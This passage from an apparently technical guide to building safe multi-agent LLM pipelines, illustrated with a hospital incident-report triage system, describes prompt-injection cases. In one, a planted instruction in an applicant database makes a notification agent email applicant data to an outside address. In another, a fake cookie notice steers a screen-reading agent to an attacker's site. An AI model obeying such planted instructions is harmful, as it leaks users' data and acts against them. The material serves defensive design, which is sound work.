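Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect this to become difficult in companies with hundreds of tools, where rules can duplicate or contradict one another. They suggest allowing low-risk actions, asking the user about moderate-risk ones and keeping the full checks for irreversible ones. Users would then see fewer approval requests and be less likely to approve them without reading. Tallam and Miller also point out that CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text that an attacker has persuaded the user to paste in. To make CaMeL more efficient, they propose reusing plans already known to be safe and extracting structured data with ordinary code, which together cut token use and response time by up to half in their internal tests.

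CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every agent ran CaMeL separately. The researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The orchestrator got the applicants' details from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise them, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The planner never read the planted instruction, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

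The test used no policies, but a policy based on where the address came from would probably not have helped, because chaining had erased the record of its origin and the notification agent had received it in what looked like a trusted request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by dividing each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner can read, and data, which it can handle only through labels. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with divided messages. Most of this improvement came from older models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5%.

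On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Dividing the messages lowered it by only about three more points on average. Most failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before they saw any data. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the orchestrator's program continued as if nothing had changed.

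### Scheduled graphs

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Hu, 2026) proposes fixed scheduling for agent systems in general. Hu surveyed 70 open-source projects and found that 42 used an *agent loop*, in which a model reads everything that has happened so far and chooses the next step. Hu would instead have a planner draw a graph of all the steps in advance. Ordinary code would then run each step once the steps it depends on had finished, and could run independent steps at the same time.

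The graph could not change during a run. If a step failed, the system would first retry it, then try a local repair, and only then ask for a new version of the plan. Hu argues that this lets people tell afterwards which plan led to which action, and proves that a run must end if certain assumptions hold.

Nobody has tested the design, which Hu describes as a proposal without an implementation or experimental results. In the paper's main example, a bug fix takes 6 rounds instead of the 11 turns of an agent loop, but Hu worked out these counts without running the system, assuming that the planner would find all the independent steps and the model would carry each one out correctly. The example also seems to race two alternative fixes against each other, which the design elsewhere rules out.

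The hospital already has a simple graph of this kind, with four independent checks followed by the router. People designed the graph, so the hospital doesn't depend on a model to plan well. In Hu's general design, a model might still write the graph, so fixed scheduling would make the model's decisions easier to inspect but wouldn't remove them.

### The judgement hidden in rules

The hospital's router only applies a table, so its routing depends on judgements the office made when it wrote that table. The office decided that 12 categories were enough, that ten minutes was long enough to wait for an answer, and that a report with four unremarkable answers could go to the general list without a mark. Each of these choices affects who reads a report, and a different office might reasonably have chosen otherwise.

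Tie-breaks also involve judgement. The table avoids them by letting a report appear on several lists, but this takes more reading time. Staff can read 120 reports a day, so if 30 reports need two readers, staff will get through only 90 different reports. The office could save time by putting each report on only one list, but it would then have to decide whether a report of a patient hurt by a broken hoist should go to the nurse or the equipment team. The order of the rows would then rank the two problems.

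Judgements in a table are at least easy to find. A nurse who disagrees with a row can point to it, and the office can count how many past reports a change would have affected. It is much harder to find out why a model sent one report to the nurse and a similar one to the general list.

But a fixed rule can be wrong for a case that nobody foresaw, and it will then be wrong every time that case occurs. Suppose a visitor reports seeing a man whom nobody recognised in the medicine store. The category is "medicines" and the other three answers are correctly "no", so the last row applies and the report joins the general list unmarked, perhaps next to a complaint about a late prescription. A model that read the report might well have alerted somebody, but it might also have followed an instruction in another report not to alert anyone.

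This sort of mistake is hard to detect because the hospital's router would produce no error for the report about the stranger in the medicine store. In Malik's system, by contrast, a fixed workflow failed when a software update on a network device changed the format of the command output it read. The system detected the failure and handed the work back to a model until the workflow was reliable again. The office could have someone regularly read a random sample of the reports that reached the last row, and add a category or a question when the same kind of problem keeps appearing.

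### Steering a fixed branch

Fixed rules also can't correct a false answer. If a hidden instruction changes the harm answer from "yes" to "no", the router will follow its table and leave the report off the nurse's list. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*. The attacker supplies a false value that sends the program down an existing branch, without adding any new action.

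One study tested plans written in advance for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. The agents retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen as they went.

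In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The quarantined model reported the fake notice's location, and the agent clicked on it and ended up on the attacker's website. Every action was part of the plan, which included a step for closing cookie notices. CaMeL's policies are little help here because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm the first one's output, but they also devised attacks aimed at each of these checks.

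Peters-Gill and colleagues' guarantee allows branch steering, since it only prevents untrusted data from adding new paths. Garby and colleagues proved a stricter property, noninterference, for their language. It would prevent untrusted data from changing the outcome this way unless the program explicitly endorsed the data. The hospital can't apply that standard to its router, because the router's purpose is to send untrusted reports to different places based on answers about them.

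The office can instead make sure that no branch does much damage. It should assume that whoever writes a report can choose any row of the table, and work out the worst that could happen. A row that automatically closed reports of "near misses" would let a visitor make a report disappear, so every row should lead to a person. The conflict rows will catch some false answers, but all four calls read the same report, so one hidden instruction could make them give false answers that agree. The report would then go onto the general list unmarked and could be one of the 80 that nobody reads that day.

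## Showing several outputs without merging or ranking them

After the router adds a report to someone's list, that person sees the report and its four answers on a screen. Merging the answers or ranking the reports on that screen can undo much of the earlier work.

### What each way of combining outputs hides

The hospital's four checks answer different questions, so a vote among them would make no sense. Merging is more tempting when several models answer the same question. Suppose the office asks five models whether report 117, about the patient with the swollen wrist, describes harm. One returns "yes", one "unclear" and three "no".

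| Method | What staff see | What staff cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side display | All five answers | Why each model answered as it did |
| Majority vote | "No" | That two of the five models did not answer "no" |
| Average, with yes = 1, unclear = 0.5 and no = 0 | 0.3 | Whether any model answered "yes", since three "unclear" and two "no" also average 0.3 |
| Written synthesis | "Probably no injury" | How many models disagreed, and what "probably" means |
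| A model as judge | The answer the judge prefers | The other answers, and what swayed the judge |

A vote discards the minority answer even when it is right. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a system in which four models proposed answers and voted on them. One question asked how many of six stars a telescope instrument could detect. Claude Sonnet 4 ruled out one star as too bright for the detector and correctly answered two. The other three models answered three, and that became the system's answer.

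Averaging also requires someone to turn words into numbers. If "yes" counts as 1 and "unclear" as 0.5, two "unclear" answers count as much as one "yes", though nobody at the hospital decided that they should. A written synthesis also brings back the security risks of free text.

Side-by-side display leaves out the least but takes the most reading. If five models answered all four questions, staff would see 20 answers beside each report. Reading them at three seconds each would take a minute per report, or two hours a day for 120 reports. Staff would have time for fewer reports, so the office should have a good reason for adding more models.

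### How a ranking slips in

A screen that shows every answer can still rank the reports by the order in which it lists them. A seemingly neutral order, such as alphabetical by category name, always puts "equipment fault" well above "violence".

Length and truncation also affect what the reader sees. If each row shows only the first 150 characters, a report that starts with the ward and the time and mentions a broken hip only at the end looks routine. A reader in a hurry may skip the longest reports.

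A label such as "serious incident" ranks reports, as an earlier section explained. Colour can also rank them, for example if "yes" appears in red for harm and in grey for equipment.

Confidence scores can mean different things for different models, even though they look more objective. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On one set of questions, Solar Decide's average confidence in its choices was 90%, but only 67% of them were correct. If the office sorted outputs by such a score, overconfident errors would rank high along with correct answers.

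Preselected defaults are easy to miss because nobody has to do anything for them to take effect. If the form for closing a report opens with "no further action" already ticked, a tired reader can close the report without making a decision. A filter set to "patient harmed" by default hides all other reports until somebody changes it.

### Order effects in model judges

If the office tries to avoid these problems by having a model decide which reports matter most, the model's choice can depend on the order in which it reads them. Researchers usually measure this effect by asking a model to judge two answers to a question, then swapping the answers and checking whether the verdict changes.

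*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on pairs of chatbot answers. A judge with no position bias would choose the answer in each position half the time. The actual share differed from half by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when a prompt was repeated, yet both had a position bias of more than 10 points, so running the same prompt twice does not reveal this bias.

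The newest general-purpose models have less position bias. Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the order, beyond those that changed when they repeated the same prompt. The figure was at most 6 in 100 for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. But all eight typed decision models had a position bias, of up to 24 in 100, although every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. The typed models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, so builders who want typed outputs may well choose them.

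Forcing a judge to start with its verdict can make the verdict depend more on the order of the answers. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares two ways to get a verdict from small judges. One takes the more probable of the two permitted answers at the first token, as constrained decoding does, and the other lets the judge write first. On 924 pairs where a judge would not otherwise have started with a verdict, the forced verdict changed with the order 90% of the time, compared with 48% when the judge could write first. In 827 of the 829 cases where the forced verdict changed, the judge had picked whichever answer came first. All the judges in this comparison were versions of Qwen3 with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Still, this result is another reason to let a model reason before it gives a typed answer and to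 permit "unclear" as an answer.

The size of the bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on chatbot answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a much stronger effect for the same model on summaries. The model's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. The office would therefore have to test a judge on the office's own reports.

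Ranking a whole list has similar problems. *Ranked by Position* (2026) reports that a film's average rank in a model's output varied by about three places when researchers moved it through every position in the input and kept the other films the same. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports that correcting a model's overall preference for certain positions does not make its rankings consistent. If the office gave a model 200 reports to rank, the result could therefore keep some of the original order.

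One remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and average the two probabilities from a typed decision model. This removes the bias by construction but doubles the number of calls. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. When the verdict changes with the order, the office would learn more from "no stable preference" than from an average. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the order made no difference, but on only 47% to 51% of those where it did.

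Swapping the order doesn't correct for other irrelevant features. When the better of two answers was rewritten in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model dropped from 99% to 42%, and tone affected the 2026 language models about as much. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would explain part of the drop. But a judge might well treat an angry account of someone's fall differently from a calm account of the same fall.

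### Which 80 reports wait

When the office has 200 reports and time for only 120, the order in which staff handle them determines which 80 wait. Even if the office declared no order, staff would still have to pick up one report before another. A pipeline therefore cannot avoid giving some reports priority, but the office can write down and publish its rule.

The lists from the previous section determine who reads a report, and the same ordering rule can apply within each list. Treating the staff's time as a single pool makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose also that 10 of the 200 reports describe a hazard that could injure somebody else within a day, such as a hoist with a failing battery. Leaving a complaint about a late meal until tomorrow does little harm, but the hoist might drop another patient tonight.

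**Arrival order** is easy to understand, and model errors can't affect it. But if reports arrive evenly around the clock and staff read the first 120 after midnight, every report that arrives after 2:24 p.m. waits. That always includes the evening shift's reports, and it would include all 10 hazards if they all appeared in the evening. The office could put unread reports at the front of the next day's queue, but the queue would grow by 80 a day. After ten days, 800 reports would be waiting, and staff would take almost a week to reach a new one.

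**Random order** is fair to the evening shift. Every report has a 40% chance of waiting, so on average 4 of the 10 hazards wait, and staff would read all 10 on the same day only about one day in 200. Nobody can improve a report's chances by filing early or using dramatic language, but a lethal fault is as likely to wait as a complaint about a meal.

**A published urgency rule** might put a report first if its harm or equipment answer is "yes" or "unclear", or if either check failed, and draw the rest at random. Suppose 70 reports qualify, including 9 of the 10 hazards. Staff read all 70 and have time for 50 of the other 130. The models missed the tenth hazard, so it has an 80 in 130 chance (about 62%) of waiting. On average, 0.6 hazards wait, compared with 4 if all the reports were drawn at random.

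The urgency rule is better overall in this example, but it gives the report of the hazard that the models missed a lower chance of getting a place than random order would. Someone who hides an instruction in a report also has more to gain from a false "no" under this rule. On a day when 130 reports qualify as urgent, the rule could exclude all the others. The office can prevent this by reserving, say, 20 of the 120 places for a random draw from the rest, to check for what the models may have missed. On such a day, 30 urgent reports would then wait instead of 10.

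The harm question is also an imperfect guide to urgency, because it asks about what has already happened. A patient whose wrist has been treated may be in no further danger, while a hoist involved in a near miss may still be in use. The office could add a question to the reporting form, such as "Could this hurt someone else today?", and put reports marked "yes" first. Reporters might tick "yes" too readily, so the office would need to watch how many did.

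Reordering the reports can't make up for the missing staff. If the shortage continues, the office will fall short by 29,200 reports a year, and it needs either more readers or a declared rule for closing reports unread.

### How much several judgements are worth

Since the urgency rule relies on the models' answers, the office might want several models to answer the harm question. The benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

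Suppose n models each give a numerical judgement with variance s², and the correlation between any two of them is r. The variance of their sum is ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.68s². Averaging m independent judgements would give s²/m, or 0.2s² for five judges. The five models therefore reduce the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would (1/0.68). At this correlation, the variance cannot fall below 0.6s², however many models the office adds.

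The formula covers only random variation. If all five models misread "#NOF", the shorthand for a broken hip, their average contains the same mistake.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which by the same formula makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

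Agreement was also much weaker evidence than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent errors. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Using models from different companies hardly helped, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more correlated. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a few "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent judges on the same material, so ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain the correlation.

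In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

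Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models are wrong together on a share β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of them. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or about 5%. Chen also tried to predict which of 15 models would be right on each question, but using the predictions to choose a model gave almost no improvement over always using the best one.

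The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine β. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one pattern, each model is wrong alone on one question, and all three are wrong on the fourth. In another, each pair of models is wrong together on one question, and all three are right on the fourth. In both patterns, each model is wrong half the time and the correlation between any two is zero, but all three are wrong together only in the first. The office would therefore have to count joint failures directly, using reports that staff had already checked.

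### The case for combining

Some systems do gain from combining outputs. ORCH, which Zhou and Chan (2026), in *ORCH*, describe as "many analyses, one merge", works in three steps:

1. One model splits a question into three sub-questions.
2. Three different models each write an analysis of about 500 words on one of them.
3. A merging model reads the three analyses and chooses the final answer.

Zhou and Chan compared ORCH with the same three models working alone and with a majority vote, on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks.

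| Benchmark | Best single model | Majority vote | ORCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, four options) | 76.7% | 74.0% | 81.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options) | 55.7% | 50.7% | 73.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0% | 39.7% | 94.0% |

ORCH cost about three times as much as the vote, and on MMLU-Pro it took 18 seconds per question instead of 3. Its lead over the best single model on MMLU could be due to chance, but the other two leads are far too large for that.

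Merging may not explain the improvement, though. The voting models returned only an answer, while the ORCH models wrote long analyses. The single models' low scores on school mathematics suggest that they did worse because they had no room to work through the problems. A fairer test would let each model write an analysis of the whole question before voting. Removing one of the three models lowered the MMLU-Pro score only from 73.3% to 70.0%.

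ORCH can also return an answer that none of its models proposed, because the merging model draws its own conclusion from their analyses. This helps when each analysis covers only part of a problem. In the hospital, a merging model would add a fifth judgement that staff could not trace to any of the four checks.

Tian and colleagues gave each of their four models the other models' answers and let it respond with a new one. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 first chose the wrong distance to a quasar, then identified the disagreement among the models, redid the calculation and got the right answer. Two of the other three models then chose that answer too. Isolated calls can't correct themselves in this way because they don't receive one another's answers.

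But the system did not beat its strongest member by a statistically significant margin on any of three benchmarks. On one set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 87.4%, compared with 85.9% for the best single model. At least one of the four models had the right answer on 95.5% of the questions, so on at least 8% of them the discussion and vote produced a wrong answer even though a model had the right one.

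The voting arrangements also changed the result. By default, the models couldn't see which model had written each answer or how the others had voted. When Tian and colleagues revealed who wrote each answer, GPT-5's votes for its own answer rose from 81% to 88%, and ties rose from 14% to 23% of questions. When they instead revealed the votes so far, the answer with the first vote won 68% of the time, up from 54%, so the result can depend partly on who votes first.

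The evidence is mixed on whether debate, in which models exchange arguments over several rounds, works better than a vote. Debate is meant to let models find one another's mistakes, but *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Smit and others in which it did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as asking one model several times and taking the most common answer.

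Kim and colleagues ran their own comparison of five designs, with 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The tasks required many steps and tools, such as financial research and software repair. The average results were:

| Design | Tasks completed | Extra tokens compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | None |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 58% |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 263% |
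| Agents under a central orchestrator | 46.3% | 285% |
| Central orchestrator plus direct exchange | 45.2% | 515% |

The study is best known for finding that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures and do not count wrong answers, so they are weaker evidence against the hospital's design than they seem. The multi-agent designs failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other properties of the designs.

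The "independent" design differs from the hospital's, too. Its agents worked separately on long tasks, and software then joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Nobody read the separate outputs before the researchers scored the result. In the hospital, each call answers a complete question and a person compares the outputs, at least for the 120 reports that staff read.

The best design depended heavily on the task. On financial research, which splits into separate parts, agents with a central orchestrator did 81% better than a single agent, and independent agents did 57% better. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, independent agents did 70% worse than the single agent and centrally coordinated agents did 50% worse. As with shared context, combining seems most useful when outputs have to fit together. The hospital's outputs don't have to, so merging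 them would save reading time but probably add little accuracy.

### A display that keeps disagreement visible

The office could set up its screen as follows:

1. Show the original report in full, or show clearly where the text continues. Require staff to open the whole report before they can close it.
2. Put the four answers beside it in a fixed order, with the same size and colour. Label each with its question, the model version and the time of the call.
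3. If several models answer one question, show every answer. Shuffle them for each report and hide the models' names until the reader has made a decision, so that a famous name or a first position carries less weight.
4. Keep marks such as "answers conflict" and "check failed" next to the answers that caused them.
5. Print the ordering rule at the top of the list, with the date and the name of the person who approved it. Show how many reports are waiting and the age of the oldest.
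6. Beside each report, state why it has its place, for example "first group: harm answer is 'yes'" or "random draw".
7. Leave every decision box empty. Include "cannot tell" among the choices, so that an unsure reader does not have to guess.
8. On a random sample of reports, hide the models' answers until the reader has recorded their own. Tian and colleagues saw models follow the votes they could see, and people may do the same.
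9. Store the reader's decision in a new field and leave the models' answers unchanged, so that a later reviewer can see who disagreed with whom.

For report 117, a nurse might see the text about the hoist, the category "fall", and "yes" for harm, equipment and staff name. If a second model had answered "no" on harm, that "no" would appear next to the first model's "yes", and the nurse would decide between them by reading the words "wrist swollen, sent for X-ray".

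## Bounding retries, recursion and the spawning of agents

A nurse can read four answers beside report 117 only after all four checks finish. When a check fails, the software may run it again. In systems with fewer restrictions than the hospital's, an agent may also keep calling tools, arguing with another agent or starting new agents. Any of these can go on without end. The loop does damage even if every output is harmless, because each pass costs money, takes capacity from other work and may repeat an action in the outside world.

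*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) calls this failure an *infinite agentic loop*. It occurs when a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions or adding to stored text, and no effective bound covers it. An *effective bound* is a limit that applies to the whole path and is enforced outside the model.

### Kinds of execution loop

| Loop | What repeats | How a hospital system could run into it |
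|---|---|---|
| Retry | A call runs again after an error or a rejected answer | The harm check keeps returning an answer outside its schema |
| Tool-call cycle | An agent calls a tool, reads the result and calls another | An agent keeps searching old reports for a similar fall |
| Agent conversation | Agents answer one another | Two agents debate whether a bruise counts as harm |
| Workflow cycle | A later step sends work back to an earlier one | A reviewing agent returns a report to the category agent until it approves the category |
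| Spawning | An agent starts other agents, which can start more | An investigating agent starts one agent for each witness |

The hospital's design rules out everything in this table except retries, but many useful systems need the other loops. For example, an agent that repairs software has to run the tests, read the failures and try again, and nobody can say in advance how many rounds it will take. Such a system has to limit its loops rather than rule them out.

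### Exits that a model controls

Most loops of this kind have an exit condition, but it often depends on the model's output. Hou and colleagues found an example in Bisheng, an open-source project. The code calls a model, and if the model requests a web search, the code adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting searches. It usually will, but a confusing or hostile input could cause it to continue, and the code has no cap on searches and no time limit.

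A hurried reviewer could easily miss this because the code contains a "break" statement. That statement ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tool requests in one answer, so the outer loop keeps calling the model.

A numerical limit can also be set at the wrong level. Suppose a writing agent may take at most ten turns per draft, and an evaluator returns drafts until one passes. After 50 drafts, the writer could have taken 500 turns without exceeding its limit. An effective bound would have to limit the number of drafts or the total turns across them.

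OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a "goal mode", an outer loop that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn ends, according to *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, the software consultancy Relux Works' analysis of its own logs. An agent that is only waiting for a slow job therefore checks on it repeatedly, and each check rereads a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Of the firm's 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens. People probably choose goal mode for their longest tasks, so some of that consumption was useful work. But limiting the length of a single turn would not have reduced the number of restarts.

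### Finding unbounded loops with IAL-Scan

Hou and colleagues built a tool, IAL-Scan, that looks for unbounded loops in a project's source code without running it. It works in six steps:

1. It reads the project's Python files and lists everything relevant to repetition, including loops, routing decisions, calls to models and tools, places where stored text grows, exits and limits. It knows the conventions of eight agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. If a developer registers a tool in one file and the framework calls it later, IAL-Scan records that call even though no line of the project's code makes it directly.
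2. It joins these items into a directed graph, with arrows for calls, workflow steps, retries and agents that call one another.
3. It finds the cycles by computing *strongly connected components*, which are sets of nodes where every node can reach every other. It also includes single nodes with an arrow to themselves. It ignores exits at this stage, because a program might never take them.
4. It keeps a cycle only if the agent can reach it in normal use and the cycle contains a costly action or growing text. It discards ordinary loops, such as code that reads through pages of search results.
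5. It works out what determines whether another pass happens, such as a fixed count, a model's output or an error. Then it looks for a limit that covers the entire cycle. A limit on an inner call doesn't count.
6. A language model (GPT-5.5 in the main test) reviews the doubtful cases. It can remove a warning but cannot add one.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, totaling 33 million lines of Python. The first five steps flagged 340 cycles in 264 projects, and the model reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%.

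| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Agent conversations without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system without a bound | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those tested, but the true share must be higher because the tool misses some loops. The researchers confirmed the 68 failures by inspecting code, which means that nothing is certain to stop these loops, though some may never run away in practice.

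Retries were the most common pattern, perhaps because they look harmless. In one project, a planner asked a model for a plan and repeated the request until it could parse the answer. The code ignored parsing errors and had no limit on attempts, so a model that repeated the same formatting mistake would have kept the planner running. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the code responded to an empty answer by adding a message that asked for "a real output" and calling the model again. Each pass also made the prompt longer, and 19 of the 68 failures could fill the model's context window in this way.

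Two frameworks, LangGraph and AutoGen, accounted for 45 of the 68 failures. In both, developers create loops by connecting agents through the framework's functions, and the loops are not visible in the code itself. Popular frameworks would also produce more failures simply because more projects use them.

#### Comparison with model-based review

Hou and colleagues tested whether a capable model could find these loops by reading the code. They used GPT-5.5 throughout and allowed three minutes for each of the 264 projects with flagged cycles.

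| Method | Reports | Of the 68 confirmed failures, found | Average tokens per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 | 4,200 |
| Codex, reading the whole project | 140 | 50 | 141,900 |
| GPT-5.5, reading one file at a time | 183 | 23 | 18,100 |

The comparison is biased towards IAL-Scan because the 68 failures are the ones it reported itself. The researchers also checked the other methods' additional reports and confirmed seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. Codex hit the time limit or an error in 75 of the projects, and the file-by-file method received only 12,958 of 34,634 files, many of them cut short. Both would probably have found more with more time and money. The difference in token use is more convincing, since Codex used about 34 times as many tokens and still found fewer of the failures.

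IAL-Scan's results vary between runs because its last step uses a model. The first five steps flagged the same 340 cycles every time, but the final reports from three complete runs included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. With other models doing the last step, the reports included only 41 to 54. A builder checking a single project could skip the last step and read every flagged cycle, since 340 cycles in 264 projects is an average of about 1.3 per project.

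#### What IAL-Scan cannot see

IAL-Scan reads only Python projects that use the eight frameworks, and it has limited support for custom schedulers and for stopping rules that depend on outside systems. It would probably miss a hospital loop in which agents file follow-up reports, because the loop passes through a database outside the program. It also can't detect an agent that stays within its limits but makes no progress, because progress depends on what the text means.

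The tool can miss a bound as well as a loop. All six false alarms involved a real limit that was hard to recognise. In one, the project relied on a framework default of three iterations that did not appear in its own code.

### How small limits multiply

A system can have a sensible limit on every loop and still make far too many calls, because nested limits multiply. Suppose the hospital's orchestrator tries each check up to three times, the software library that contacts the model provider tries each request up to three times, and the job scheduler runs a failed job up to three times. One check can then lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls, and the day's 800 checks can lead to 21,600.

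If the limit of three in each setting counts *retries* after the original attempt, each layer allows four attempts. One check can then lead to 4³ = 64 calls, and the day's checks can lead to 51,200.

Retries add few calls on an ordinary day. If each call fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, a check needs about 1.11 calls on average, or 889 a day for all 800 checks. But failures often happen together. If the provider's service goes down or an engineer breaks a schema, every call fails and every check uses all 27 attempts. The system therefore makes the most calls when retrying is least likely to help, and a trial run on a normal day would not reveal the problem. If only one layer retries, the worst case falls to 2,400 calls a day.

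Spawning grows in the same way. If every agent starts b others, down to depth d, the total number of agents, including the original, is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

If each agent spawns five children, down to a depth of three, the tree contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. One more generation brings the total to 781. If each of the 156 agents may take 20 turns, one request can lead to 3,120 model calls. If each of the hospital's 200 reports started such a tree, there could be 624,000 calls.

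### What each bound misses

Builders can choose from several kinds of bound, and each leaves a different gap.

| Bound | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic design | Prevents any kind of call from triggering itself | Routes missing from the diagram, and very wide systems |
| Depth limit | Generations of agents | One agent that starts hundreds of children directly |
| Fan-out limit | Children per agent | Many generations, and children started one after another if the limit counts only those running |
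| Hop counter | How often a message or report can trigger another | Several follow-ups at each hop, and copies that lose the count |
| Shared budget | Total calls, tokens or money | Harm from a single action, and useful work that the loop crowds out |
| Timeout | Elapsed time | Fast or parallel calls, and work that continues after the caller has given up |
| Duplicate detection | Repeated actions | Repeats with slightly different wording |

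An acyclic design is the strongest of these where the task permits it, but it doesn't limit how many calls one request makes, since it could still send each report to a thousand agents.

A hop counter could limit the hospital's follow-up reports. The software would mark a report from a person as hop 0 and a follow-up to it as hop 1, and refuse to create anything beyond, say, hop 3. If each report leads to one follow-up, 200 reports become 800 and the process ends. If each leads to two, they become 200 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 3,000 reports, which take 12,000 calls. The office would therefore also need to limit follow-ups per report. The counter also fails if a nurse retypes a follow-up into a new form, because the new report starts at hop 0.

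Timeouts combined with retries often create extra work. If the orchestrator times out a slow call after a minute and retries it, the provider may still be processing the original. The pipeline's operator then pays for both calls, and the retry adds to the load that made the first one slow.

Duplicate detection usually compares a call's tool name and parameters with those of recent calls. This catches an agent that repeats a failed request exactly, but misses one that changes a word in a search. If the matching is too loose, it will block legitimate repetition, such as asking every few minutes whether a job has finished.

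#### What a shared budget should count

A limit on the number of calls is simple, but some calls use far more tokens than others. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to a conversation and the model rereads all of it every time. Ten turns then use 55,000 tokens, while 100 turns use about 5 million, which is 92 times as many tokens for ten times as many calls.

In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user compared two similar Codex runs. One started 352 subagents in a new session. The other started 360 from a long conversation and used 2.6 times as much of the user's allowance. Another user found in the source code that new subagents inherit most of the parent's conversation by default. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that capping the number of agents is a poor way to limit usage. It is another reason to start each call with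 only the text that call needs.

The budget also has to cover the whole loop. If the hospital allowed eight calls for each new report, and an agent could file reports, every follow-up report would add eight more calls.

Agents running in parallel can exceed a shared budget if the program checks the budget before each call but deducts the call only afterwards. If one call remains and 100 agents check at the same moment, all 100 may proceed. The program should check the budget and deduct the call before the call starts, in a single step that two agents can't perform at once.

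### Lent budgets in L3M

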